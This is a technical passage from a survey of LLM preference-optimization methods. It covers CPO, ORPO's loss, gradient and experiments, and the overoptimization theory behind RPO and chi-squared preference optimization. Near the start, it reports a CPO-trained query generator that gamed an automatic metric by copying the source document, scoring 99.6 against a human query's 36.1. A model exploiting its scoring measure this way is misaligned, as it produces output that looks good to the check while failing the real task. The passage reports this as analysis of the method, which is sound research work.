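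With the original prompts, CPO lowered search quality on three of four test collections compared with the untrained Llama model. On TREC-COVID, a collection of medical papers, the score fell from 0.845 to 0.778. The score rose only on ArguAna, a collection of arguments, from 0.126 to 0.253, but a standard keyword search scored 0.397 there.

The trained model's queries scored higher on the automatic measure, but that measure was easy to exploit. It combined word overlap with similarity of meaning, so a copy of the document would get the highest score. In one example from a set of scientific abstracts, the CPO model repeated the document and scored 99.6 out of 100, while the human query scored 36.1. Krastev and colleagues had capped the training queries' scores to exclude such copies, but the trained model still produced them occasionally.

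## ORPO: supervised fine-tuning with an odds-ratio term

Hong and colleagues designed ORPO as a change to supervised fine-tuning, not as a step that follows it. They started from the pilot run on OPT-350M, in which training on the chosen responses in HH-RLHF also made the rejected ones more likely. Supervised training moves a base model towards the subject and format of the data, and they wanted to keep that effect while penalizing the rejected style. They took the idea for the penalty from unlikelihood training, a 2019 method that lowers the probability of a set of unwanted tokens, such as words the model has just used. ORPO uses the rejected response in place of that set.

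### The loss and its one weight

Write $p_w$ and $p_l$ for the length-averaged likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses, and $o=p/(1-p)$ for the odds. The ORPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log p_w-\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{o_w}{o_l}\Big)\Big]$$

The first part is the supervised term, averaged over tokens. The second is the preference term, whose margin is the log odds ratio. ORPO uses no reference model, so a training step needs two forward passes per preference pair instead of DPO's four. Hong and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 for Mistral 7B, 0.2 for Llama-2 7B and 0.25 for Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters).

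*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes sample code for Hugging Face's TRL library in which ORPO's $\lambda$ is called "beta", a name easily confused with DPO's beta. ORPO's setting multiplies the whole preference term, so a larger value makes the term stronger, whereas DPO's beta sits inside the sigmoid. A value carried over from one method to the other therefore has a different effect.

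The supervised loss keeps the policy near the chosen responses, while the KL penalty in other methods keeps it near the starting model, so the guide is only partly right to liken the two.

### The gradient, with two corrections

To find the gradient of the preference term, start from $\log o=\log p-\log(1-p)$. The second logarithm has the gradient $-\frac{p}{1-p}\nabla_\theta\log p$, so

$$\nabla_\theta\log o=\Big(1+\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log p=\frac{\nabla_\theta\log p}{1-p}$$

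The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$. With $z=\log(o_w/o_l)$, the weight of a pair is

$$\delta=\sigma(-z)=\frac{1}{1+o_w/o_l}=\frac{o_l}{o_w+o_l}$$

Like the pair weight in DPO, it is 0.5 at a margin of zero and falls as the margin grows. Together with the supervised term, this gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(1+\frac{\lambda\delta}{1-p_w}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log p_w-\frac{\lambda\delta}{1-p_l}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_l\Big]$$

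Hong and colleagues omit the leading minus sign from the gradient of the preference term. Their appendix differentiates $\log\sigma$, but the loss has $-\log\sigma$. Gradient descent with the printed formula would make the chosen response less likely. (The appendix also drops a minus sign from the gradient of $\log(1-p)$, but the next line is correct again.) The error should not have affected their experiments, since training software normally derives the gradient from the loss.

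The paper's second slip is to say that the factor $1/(1-p)$ amplifies the gradient when the likelihood $p$ of a response is low. The factor increases with the likelihood, from 1.05 at $p = 0.05$ to 10 at $p = 0.9$.

A single-token response shows where the factor comes from. The token's log-odds equal its logit minus a quantity that depends only on the other tokens' logits, so raising its logit by a small amount raises its log-odds by the same amount, however probable the token already is. Its log-probability rises by only $1-p$ times that amount. Supervised training therefore slows down on tokens the model already predicts well, and dividing by $1-p$ removes this slowdown.

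### How strong the preference term is

Suppose both responses have an average log-probability of −1 per token, which makes $p$ about 0.37 for each. With $\lambda=0.1$, the gradient of the preference term with respect to the chosen response's average log-probability has a magnitude of $0.1\times0.5/0.63$, or about 0.08, compared with 1 for the supervised term.

The next table extends the example, again with $\lambda=0.1$. Its last column shows the pull on each response when the margin is the log probability ratio, $\log(p_w/p_l)$, instead of the log odds ratio.

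| $p_w$ | $p_l$ | Odds ratio: pull on chosen | Odds ratio: pull on rejected | Probability ratio: pull on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.050 |
| 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.114 | 0.180 | 0.062 |
| 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.070 | 0.045 | 0.038 |
| 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.061 | 0.010 | 0.029 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.050 |

In most of these cases the supervised term is roughly ten or more times as strong as the preference term. The exception is the last row, where both responses are very likely and the odds change quickly.

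Once the model clearly prefers the chosen response, as in the fifth row, the push against the rejected one nearly disappears, but most of the extra pull on the chosen one remains. DPO and CPO lack this property. The pull remains because $\delta$ shrinks as $p_w$ approaches one while $1/(1-p_w)$ grows at the same rate, so their product approaches $o_l$. On pairs that the model already separates well, the preference term therefore mostly adds a little more supervised training.

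Answer length matters less in ORPO than in DPO+NLL with an averaged supervised term. Both parts of the ORPO loss use the average log-probability per token, so a given $\lambda$ weights them the same way for an answer of 20 tokens as for one of 1,000.

### When odds differ from probabilities

Odds and probabilities are almost the same thing when probabilities are small. The two possible margins separate only as the likelihoods grow.

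| $p_w$ | $p_l$ | Log odds ratio | Log probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.234 | 0.223 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.405 | 0.182 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.811 | 0.118 |

Using odds instead of probabilities therefore matters only because ORPO averages over length. Without averaging, two responses of 200 tokens with average likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.5 would have total probabilities so small (about $4\times10^{-45}$ for the first) that their odds and probabilities would be nearly equal. The margin would also be 36 instead of 0.4, where the sigmoid is flat and the pair has no effect on training. DPO shrinks such differences with a beta of about 0.1, and ORPO gets a similar result by dividing by length.

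Averaging also changes what the odds mean. Hong and colleagues explain that odds of $k$ mean the model is $k$ times more likely to generate a response than not to generate it. That is true of odds computed from the response's actual probability, but not from its average likelihood. For a 200-token response, an average likelihood of 0.6 gives odds of 1.5, but the model will practically never produce that exact text.

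"ORPO: Monolithic Preference Optimization without Reference Model" argues that the odds ratio discriminates more gently than the probability ratio. It plots the logs of both ratios for 50,000 pairs of numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the log odds ratio spreads more widely. The exact standard deviations are 2.57 for the log odds ratio and 1.41 for the log probability ratio. Multiplying the log probability ratio by a beta of 0.2, as DPO-like methods do, cuts its standard deviation to 0.28. With the odds ratio, a loss can therefore reach a given margin through a smaller change in the likelihoods.

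Suppose both likelihoods start at 0.5 and training lowers only the rejected one until the margin is 2. The rejected likelihood has to fall to 0.12 with the odds ratio, to 0.07 with the probability ratio, and to about 0.00002 with the probability ratio and a beta of 0.2. Hong and colleagues worry that such heavy suppression would damage the model's text in a run that combines supervised and preference training.

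The argument holds for likelihoods spread evenly between 0 and 1, but real likelihoods need not be spread that way. If both start at 0.05, the rejected likelihood must fall to 0.0071 with the odds ratio and 0.0068 with the probability ratio, so the odds ratio is hardly gentler. It also pushes harder at the start of training, as the first table shows, and then weakens sooner.

Hong and colleagues also compared the two ratios in training, on UltraFeedback. With the probability ratio, the average log-probability of the rejected responses quickly dropped below −4 per token. With the odds ratio, it fell that far only after the model had begun to overfit. This supports their choice of the odds ratio, but they used the same settings for both versions, and a smaller $\lambda$ might have limited the drop with the probability ratio too.

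Zhao and colleagues reach a less flattering view of the odds ratio. They show that ORPO's preference term never exceeds

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{1-p_l}\big(\log p_w-\log p_l\big)\Big)$$

and that the two are nearly equal when the likelihoods are close. This is the loss of a length-normalized DPO without a reference model, with a beta of $1/(1-p_l)$ that differs from pair to pair. (They assume that the chosen response has the higher likelihood, but the bound holds without this, because $\log o$ is a convex function of $\log p$.) The implied beta is 1.05 at a rejected likelihood of 0.05, 1.6 at 0.37 and 5 at 0.8. On this reading, most of what looks new in the odds ratio is length normalization, which SimPO later made explicit. What is left over is a beta that increases for rejected responses the model finds likely.

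Several versions of the ORPO formula in later papers are wrong or incomplete. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) calls the plain ratio of two response probabilities an odds ratio and leaves out the supervised term, so its version lacks both of ORPO's distinctive parts. *Aligning to What?* (2025) also omits the supervised term, and it describes ORPO as relying on relative preferences rather than absolute probabilities. The odds ratio does depend on absolute probabilities, which is how it differs from the probability ratio.

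*Can LLMs Identify Gaps and Misconceptions in Students' Code Explanations?* (2025) puts the odds ratio, rather than its logarithm, inside the sigmoid, which may be a misprint. An odds ratio is never negative, so with this formula the loss on a pair could never exceed 0.69, however badly the model ranked the two responses.

### The original experiments

The experiments date from early 2024, and their models are small or old by present standards. In the first of two groups of experiments, Hong and colleagues trained OPT models of three sizes on HH-RLHF and on UltraFeedback. They compared ORPO with one epoch of supervised training on the chosen responses, and with DPO and PPO (the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF), both starting from that supervised model. They scored the answers with a reward model built from OPT-1.3B and trained on the same data set. The table shows how often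 ORPO's answer scored higher.

| Data and model | Against SFT | Against SFT + DPO | Against SFT + PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 125M | 84.0% | 41.7% | 66.1% |
| HH-RLHF, 350M | 82.7% | 49.4% | 79.4% |
| HH-RLHF, 1.3B | 78.0% | 70.9% | 65.9% |
| UltraFeedback, 125M | 73.2% | 48.8% | 71.4% |
| UltraFeedback, 350M | 80.5% | 50.5% | 85.8% |
| UltraFeedback, 1.3B | 69.4% | 57.8% | 65.7% |

ORPO beat supervised training in every comparison. It lost to DPO with the smallest model, roughly tied with it with the middle one and beat it with the largest. Hong and colleagues infer that ORPO's advantage grows with scale, but three sizes are weak evidence for a trend, and its steepness differs between the two data sets.

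Another weakness is the judge, a 1.3B-parameter reward model trained on the same comparisons as ORPO and DPO. A model of that size is a crude measure of quality, and its scores can show which method better fit the preferences in the data, including the mistakes. PPO had an additional handicap because it was trained against a 350M reward model but evaluated with a different one.

The second group of experiments used larger base models, trained on UltraFeedback alone and evaluated with AlpacaEval. Version 1.0 compares their answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and uses GPT-4 as the judge. Version 2.0 compares them with GPT-4's answers and uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The win rates are raw, not length-controlled.

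| Model | AlpacaEval 1.0 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 + SFT | 48.37% | 0.11% |
| Phi-2 + SFT + DPO | 50.63% | 0.78% |
| Phi-2 + ORPO | 71.80% | 6.35% |
| Llama-2 Chat 7B | 71.34% | 4.96% |
| Llama-2 Chat 13B | 81.09% | 7.70% |
| Llama-2 7B + ORPO | 81.26% | 9.44% |
| Zephyr β (Mistral 7B, SFT + DPO) | 90.60% | 10.99% |
| Mistral 7B + ORPO | 87.92% | 11.33% |
| Mistral 7B + ORPO, cleaned data | 91.41% | 12.20% |

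The Phi-2 rows are the only ones in this table where a single team trained ORPO and its rivals on the same data. ORPO scored 6.35% and DPO 0.78%, but DPO's score is equivalent to about six wins in 805 questions, and the supervised model it started from had about one. A DPO run that starts from such a weak model is poor evidence of what DPO can do. The Llama-2 baselines were even worse. Hong and colleagues report that supervised training, with or without DPO, produced models whose outputs they could not evaluate. They read this as evidence for ORPO, but a fault in the baseline recipe seems at least as likely, because supervised training followed by DPO was a well-tested procedure at the time.

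The models also trained for different lengths of time. The supervised baseline trained for one epoch and DPO for up to three more, with the best checkpoint usually coming from the first or second. ORPO ran for ten epochs at a somewhat higher learning rate than DPO (8e-6 against 5e-6), and Hong and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss. The selected ORPO model could therefore have trained on each chosen response up to ten times, with a supervised term that dominates the gradient. The comparison does not include a model given ten epochs of supervised training alone, which would have shown how much of the gain came from imitation.

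This objection doesn't apply to Mistral, which the paper says was trained for a single epoch with ORPO. The paper compares it with Zephyr, which another team trained from the same base model, first on its own supervised data and then with DPO on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, ORPO leads by 0.3 points with the original data and 1.2 points with the cleaned data, but each score has a standard error of about one point. On version 1.0, Zephyr β beat the ORPO model trained on the original data. Overall, ORPO roughly matched Zephyr's quality but needed only one training run and no separate supervised data set.

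Cleaning the data raised ORPO's scores by more than its original lead over Zephyr. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit formatting instructions, the share of instructions followed rose from 61.6% to 66.2%. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of ten, the score rose only slightly, from 7.23 to 7.32. Both ORPO models were weak in coding and mathematics, which Hong and colleagues attribute to a lack of such examples among the 61,000 in UltraFeedback.

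### Less variety for the same prompt

Hong and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 160 AlpacaEval questions from each of the ORPO and DPO versions of Phi-2 and Llama-2. They turned the answers into vectors with an embedding model and measured how similar the vectors were, with higher similarity meaning less variety.

| Model | Similarity among answers to one prompt | Similarity among answers to different prompts |
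|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 + SFT + DPO | 0.801 | 0.602 |
| Phi-2 + ORPO | 0.891 | 0.517 |
| Llama-2 + SFT + DPO | 0.889 | 0.566 |
| Llama-2 + ORPO | 0.901 | 0.509 |

A model trained with ORPO gave more similar answers to the same prompt than one trained with DPO, and more varied answers across different prompts. Hong and colleagues infer that ORPO concentrates probability on the desired tokens, while DPO leaves a smoother distribution. They also infer that ORPO's answers are more specific to the instruction.

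The first inference is consistent with the gradient, because a strong supervised term rewards certainty about each token of the chosen response. Ten epochs of plain supervised training might have the same effect. The comparison between prompts is harder to interpret. The DPO version of Phi-2 almost never won on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the DPO version of Llama-2 was the one whose outputs could not be evaluated. Poor answers to different prompts may resemble each other because they are generic or broken, in which case ORPO's lower similarity only shows that its answers were usable.

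### What happens as lambda grows

Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with the weight $\lambda$ set to 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. At 0.1, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones did not become less likely, so their likelihoods stayed close. At 0.5, the chosen responses still became more likely, while the rejected ones became less likely. At 1.0, both became less likely, and the gap between them widened.

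So at $\lambda=0.1$, the weight used for the Mistral results above, the preference term never makes the rejected responses less likely than they were, contrary to what ORPO's description suggests. At most it keeps them from becoming more likely along with the chosen ones, which happened in the pilot run with supervised training alone. The ablation has no run with $\lambda=0$, so it is unclear how much even this effect matters.

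The result at $\lambda = 1.0$ shows that likelihood displacement can occur even when the loss contains a supervised term. The supervised term limits how far the chosen response's probability can fall, but doesn't prevent it from falling. By the same single-pair reasoning as for DPO+NLL, if the two responses start with equal odds, the chosen response can lose at most $0.69\lambda$ units of log-probability per token. This limit is 0.069 units per token when $\lambda$ is 0.1 and 0.69 when it is 1.0, or about 14 and 139 units over 200 tokens.

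The gradient gives a condition for the fall itself. Yuan and colleagues count ORPO among the margin-based losses whose gradients can become entangled. Let $G_w$ and $G_l$ be the gradients of $\log p_w$ and $\log p_l$. A small step on one pair lowers the chosen likelihood if

$$\frac{\lambda\delta}{1-p_l}\,\langle G_w,G_l\rangle>\Big(1+\frac{\lambda\delta}{1-p_w}\Big)\|G_w\|^2$$

With both likelihoods at 0.37, the inner product must be more than about 14 times $\|G_w\|^2$ when $\lambda$ is 0.1, and more than 2.3 times when $\lambda$ is 1.0. Under plain DPO, it need only be slightly larger than $\|G_w\|^2$. Even the 2.3 threshold is demanding, because the rejected gradient must be more than twice as long as the chosen one. This can happen once the model has fitted the chosen response well and that response's gradient has shrunk. Updates on other prompts may also contribute.

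In a separate run with OPT-350M on HH-RLHF and $\lambda=1.0$, the likelihood of the chosen responses rose about as much as in supervised training, while that of the rejected ones fell. ORPO was designed to produce this behaviour, but the same $\lambda$ lowered both likelihoods in Mistral. The difference in data sets may be the whole explanation, though model size could matter too. A stronger model tends to assign higher probabilities to the tokens of a good answer, which increases $1/(1-p)$ and with it the preference term. At a likelihood of 0.7, the factor of 2.3 drops to 1.6. A value of $\lambda$ chosen on a small model may therefore be too high for a larger one.

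They also compared the Mistral models with $\lambda$ at 0.1 and 1.0 on MT-Bench. The model with the higher weight did worse in extraction, mathematics and reasoning, where answers are right or wrong, and better in the sciences, humanities and role-play, where questions are more open. They think a wide margin makes the model adapt too closely to the style of the chosen responses in the training set, which human and machine judges like in open-ended answers but which doesn't help with calculation.

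That explanation is hard to reconcile with the paper's own curves, in which the chosen responses became less likely at the higher weight. Another possibility is that the displaced probability went to other wordings and other answers. This would do little harm to role-play, where many different responses can be good, but more to arithmetic problems with one correct result. We can't tell from the measurements which explanation is right, and with only ten MT-Bench questions per category, the pattern itself might not survive a repeat.

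### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Later papers apply ORPO mostly to narrow tasks, often with small models or little data. *Multimodal Integrated Knowledge Transfer to Large Language Models through Preference Optimization* (2025) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected diagnoses for the same patient. The work on students' code explanations uses ORPO to train a model that detects gaps and misconceptions. *StoicLLM* (2026) fine-tunes Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen3-4B on a small philosophical data set, using ORPO and AlphaPO, a more recent preference loss. An instruction-tuned model has already had supervised training, so in such cases ORPO is no longer the single-stage method that Hong and colleagues proposed.

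*ORPO-Distill* (2025) uses the loss to transfer reasoning ability from a large model to a smaller one. The chosen response is a correct chain of reasoning and the rejected response is an incorrect one. The paper sets $\lambda$ to 1 because Hong and colleagues found 0.1 suitable for slight adaptation to human preferences and 1 suitable for strong adaptation. Their ablation is weak support for this choice, since the weight of 1 hurt performance on mathematics and reasoning. The training data could still justify it, because the student model should avoid incorrect reasoning, whereas the rejected answers in UltraFeedback are often acceptable and just less good than the chosen ones.

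*Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) compares ORPO with related objectives on a new task, which is to teach a model a fact in one language and carry the change over to others. For edits from English to Chinese, the tests measured whether the new fact took hold and held up under rephrasing, whether unrelated knowledge stayed intact, and whether the model could reason from the fact. ORPO had the best average, 86.41, and was especially good at preserving unrelated knowledge. CPO and KTO, a loss that needs only a good or bad label for each response, brought similar improvements over supervised training, while DPO made the model worse.

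The paper attributes DPO's decline to its lack of a supervised term. The ORPO and CPO results fit this explanation, but the KTO results don't, because KTO improved the model without a supervised term in its standard form. KTO does reward a higher likelihood for each good response individually, so the lack of a separate reward for raising the chosen response's likelihood would explain the pattern better than the lack of a supervised loss specifically.

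Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, tested ORPO and CPO on a very small OPT model, with 125 million parameters, that they had trained on 100 million words, roughly the amount of language a child might hear. The model continued telephone conversations, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote a better version of each reply. They then trained the model over five rounds, with the rewritten reply as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. They expected CPO to keep the small model close to Llama's wording and ORPO to produce more varied replies.

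| Context length and method | Language benchmarks, average | Cohesion, normalized average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens, CPO | 30.90 | 0.496 |
| 1,024 tokens, ORPO | 30.76 | 0.459 |
| 4,096 tokens, CPO | 27.30 | 0.389 |
| 4,096 tokens, ORPO | 27.18 | 0.346 |

The two methods scored almost the same on the language benchmarks, where context length had a far larger effect than the choice of loss. CPO scored higher on cohesion, and with the shorter context its replies also had a slightly richer vocabulary, contrary to what Salhan and colleagues had expected. They conclude that a weak student benefits from being held close to its teacher. In a third setting, however, ORPO scored marginally higher on cohesion (0.440 against 0.436). Human judges gave the two shorter-context models identical marks, rating their dialogues grammatical and cohesive but poor in word choice, conciseness, appropriateness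 and coherence.

*Aligning to What?* applied DPO, ORPO and a reinforcement learning method to Llama 3 models and found a less favourable result for ORPO. Over 1,000 generations, the ORPO model averaged a reward of 0.062 from one reward model and −7.004 from another. The untuned base models scored between 0.060 and 0.063 on the first and between −7.03 and −6.83 on the second. Meta's instruction-tuned versions scored 0.094 or 0.095 on the first. ORPO therefore had almost no effect on these scores, although the outcome also depends on the training data and on how well the reward models suit the task.

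Two papers from 2026 include ORPO in wider comparisons. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* uses it as the single-stage, reference-free method in a study that tests models on a different kind of text from their training data. *From Baselines to Preferences* compares ORPO, DPO and KTO under the same conditions for classifying texts about mental health. It adds separate runs with rebalanced classes because preference methods can be very sensitive to class frequency.

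Classification is an unusual setting for ORPO because a label may be only a token or two long. Its average likelihood is therefore close to its actual probability and can approach one, where the odds grow much faster than the probability. The preference term can then be as large as the supervised term even when $\lambda$ is small, so settings that work for long answers may not work for classification.

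## Does the gain come from staying close to the data?

Many reward functions can fit the same set of comparisons equally well but score responses outside it differently. Liu and colleagues argue that the supervised term in DPO+NLL counters the overoptimization this can cause. They derive the term from an objective that trains the policy against the least favourable reward that still fits the data.

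### A worst-case reward

Liu and colleagues score each policy by its worst case and pick the policy with the best score:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_r\ \Big\{\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r)\Big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss of the reward $r$ on the comparisons, so the minimizing reward must fit the data reasonably well. The term multiplied by $\eta$ favours reward functions that give the policy a low reward. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so the objective compares the policy's reward with that of a baseline policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. Without a baseline, lowering every reward by the same amount would lower the objective without changing the fit.

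In the earlier example with responses *a*, *b* and *c*, the only comparison has *a* beating *b*, so a reward of 1 for *c* fits the data exactly as well as a reward of 0. If a policy moves its probability to *c*, the minimum uses the reward of 0, so the policy doesn't benefit from the possibility that the reward is 1.

### From the worst case to an imitation loss

This problem is hard to solve directly, since every candidate policy has its own worst-case reward. Liu and colleagues therefore swap the maximum and the minimum, which is valid under a condition on the set of possible rewards. The inner problem is then the RLHF problem from the derivation of DPO, whose closed-form solution has the value $\beta\log Z(x)$. What remains is a minimization over rewards:

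$$\min_r\ \Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\beta\log Z(x)-r(x,y)\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r)\Big\}$$

The expression in square brackets is how much better the best policy scores than the baseline under $r$, after subtracting the KL penalty. Among rewards that fit the comparisons equally well, optimizing the objective therefore favors one under which a policy gains little by moving away from the baseline.

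DPO's formula for the reward, $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$, turns the bracket into $-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The reference model does not change during training, so its part is a constant. Dropping it gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

If the chosen responses serve as the baseline, this is the DPO+NLL loss with $\alpha=\eta\beta$.

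A larger KL weight, beta, in DPO would not have the same effect as the imitation loss, because beta only rescales the gradient of each pair. Across a whole data set, beta can change which pairs count most, and so change the direction of the total update, but each pair still contributes a difference between a chosen and a rejected gradient. The imitation loss adds the chosen gradient alone or, when the initial model is the baseline, the gradients of responses that are not in any pair.

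### What the error bound covers

For the max-min problem, Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained policy $\hat\pi$ can fall short of any comparison policy $\pi$. Writing $J$ for the expected true reward and $N$ for the number of pairs, they show that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^{R})^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota+4\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]}{4\sqrt N}$$

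The theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the true reward belongs to the class of rewards under consideration, and all rewards in this class lie between 0 and $R$. The quantity $\iota = \sqrt{\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}$ grows with the complexity of the class, where $\mathcal{N}$ is the number of functions needed to approximate every reward in the class closely.

$C$ measures coverage. For a pair of responses, let $\Delta_r$ be the error that $r$ makes about their difference in true reward. Then

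$$C=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_r\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[\Delta_r]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\Delta_r^2]}}\right\}$$

This quantity is large when some reward is accurate on the pairs in the data but badly wrong when it compares the policy $\pi$ with the baseline. The condition concerns only the policy $\pi$ that we compare the result with, so the data may lack bad responses altogether as long as they cover good ones. Theorists call this single-policy concentrability, unlike all-policy concentrability, which requires the data to cover every policy that training could produce.

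The bound shows how the error depends on coverage and data size, but it is far too loose to predict the quality of a language model. With 60,000 pairs, $R=1$ and $C=1$, its first part is about $0.07\,\iota$. Since the true reward lies between 0 and 1 here, the bound is informative only if $\iota$ is below about 14.5, so $\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)$ must be below about 210. For a network with billions of parameters, we should expect $\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)$ to be many orders of magnitude higher. A wider range of rewards makes the bound much looser, because $(1+e^R)^2$ rises from 14 at $R=1$ to about 22,000 at $R=5$.

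The theorem also prescribes a weak supervised term. It sets $\beta=1/\sqrt N$ and makes $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, so the weight $\eta\beta$ shrinks as $1/N$. That weight is much smaller than a weight of 1 on a summed loss, at which imitation dominates.

### A stronger penalty than the KL divergence

DPO's derivation already contains a KL penalty for leaving the reference model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization, and replace it with one based on the chi-squared divergence:

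$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\Big)^2\Big]$$

They made this choice because the divergence limits how badly a learned reward can mislead the policy. If the reward has a typical error of $\varepsilon$ on responses from the reference model, its average error on the policy's own responses is at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{1+D_{\chi^2}}$. Penalizing the divergence therefore penalizes uncertainty about the reward.

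The practical method, chi-squared preference optimization ($\chi$PO), replaces $\log t$ in the DPO loss with $t+\log t$, where $t=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and clips the resulting margin. The $\log t$ term comes from a KL penalty that $\chi$PO keeps alongside the chi-squared penalty. A chi-squared penalty alone can give some responses zero probability, and the reward could not then be recovered from the policy as in DPO.

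The two penalties differ most for responses that gain a lot of probability. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the ideal policy under the KL penalty can make a response up to about $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as it is under the reference model. With the mixed penalty, the limit is on the order of $1+R/\beta$. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

If only the chosen response's log-probability changes, it must rise by 29 units for the DPO margin to reach 2.9, but only by 3.3 for the $\chi$PO margin to reach the same value before clipping. But for responses that have become much less likely, $t$ is close to zero and the $\chi$PO loss is almost the same as the DPO loss. Unlike the supervised term in RPO, $\chi$PO therefore does little to restore a chosen response whose probability has already fallen.

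### Where the exchange of maximum and minimum fails

Huang and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt and four responses, A to D, to show how the penalties differ. The reference model usually answers A or D and rarely B or C. Only two reward functions are possible. They agree on A and D, but one gives B a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0, and the other does the reverse.

With 100 pairs from the reference model, about 13% of data sets contain neither B nor C. Both rewards then fit the comparisons equally well, so the fitted reward may be the wrong one. The table shows the resulting policies for a beta of 0.1.

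| Response | Reference model | True reward | Learned reward | DPO | $\chi$PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% | 93% |
| B | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | 0.003% | 0.04% |
| C | 0.5% | 0 | 1 | 60% | 3% |
| D | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 4% |

The DPO policy has an average true reward of 0.20, worse than the reference model's 0.26. The $\chi$PO policy gets 0.47, close to the 0.5 of a policy that always answers A. Both use the same mistaken reward, but $\chi$PO puts less probability on a response that the data doesn't cover. A larger beta would make DPO more cautious here, but Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that no single beta balances caution and learning well for DPO.

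DPO also lowers the probability of every response in the data, including A. In this example, likelihood displacement and overoptimization are the same event, because the probability they lose goes to a response with a wrongly high reward.

Huang and colleagues report that DPO+NLL also fails on this problem. Exchanging B and C turns the policy for one reward into the policy for the other, so A has the same probability under both policies, and so does D. Imitating A and D therefore cannot favour either policy.

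To exchange the maximum and minimum, Liu and colleagues need the set of rewards to be convex, or nearly so. Roughly, this means the set must also contain something as good as the average of any two rewards in it. In the example, the average of the two extreme rewards gives B and C 0.5 each and fits the data equally well. The best policy for it answers A 97% of the time, and the supervised term would select this policy because it makes the responses in the data more likely. The original max-min problem gives the same cautious policy even when only the two extreme rewards are available, since A is worth 0.5 under both. So without the average, the error bound for the max-min problem still holds, but the loss that people train with may no longer solve that problem.

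Huang and colleagues call the convexity condition unrealistic for language models. A fixed network generally cannot represent the exact average of the output distributions it produces under two settings of its weights, though a large network may come close enough for the supervised term to work. Huang and colleagues' counterexample disproves a general guarantee for DPO+NLL, but it doesn't show how often real training fails this way.

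### Losses without a reference model

RPO's theory doesn't directly justify CPO or ORPO. Replacing the reference model with a uniform distribution in the derivation does produce CPO's loss, but the error bound contains the KL divergence between the comparison policy and the reference. For 200-token responses from a vocabulary of 32,000, the divergence from a uniform distribution can be about 2,000. After dividing by $\sqrt{60{,}000}$, the bound still allows an error of about 8 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. CPO's fixed weight of 1 also corresponds to an $\eta$ of 10 at a beta of 0.1, whereas the theorem requires $\eta$ to shrink as the amount of data grows.

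ORPO is further from the theory because its preference term compares the odds of length-averaged likelihoods. The derivation needs log-ratios of whole-response probabilities, since only those represent rewards in the RLHF problem. The theory doesn't cover DPOP either, because DPOP has no imitation loss that applies throughout training.

A uniform reference, as in CPO, turns the KL penalty into a reward for entropy. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) show that the reference-free SimPO loss follows from reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. When they trained models online, scoring new responses as the policy produced them, the bonus did not reliably prevent overoptimization. In some configurations, overoptimization persisted even at low learning rates, while training with a KL constraint stayed stable.

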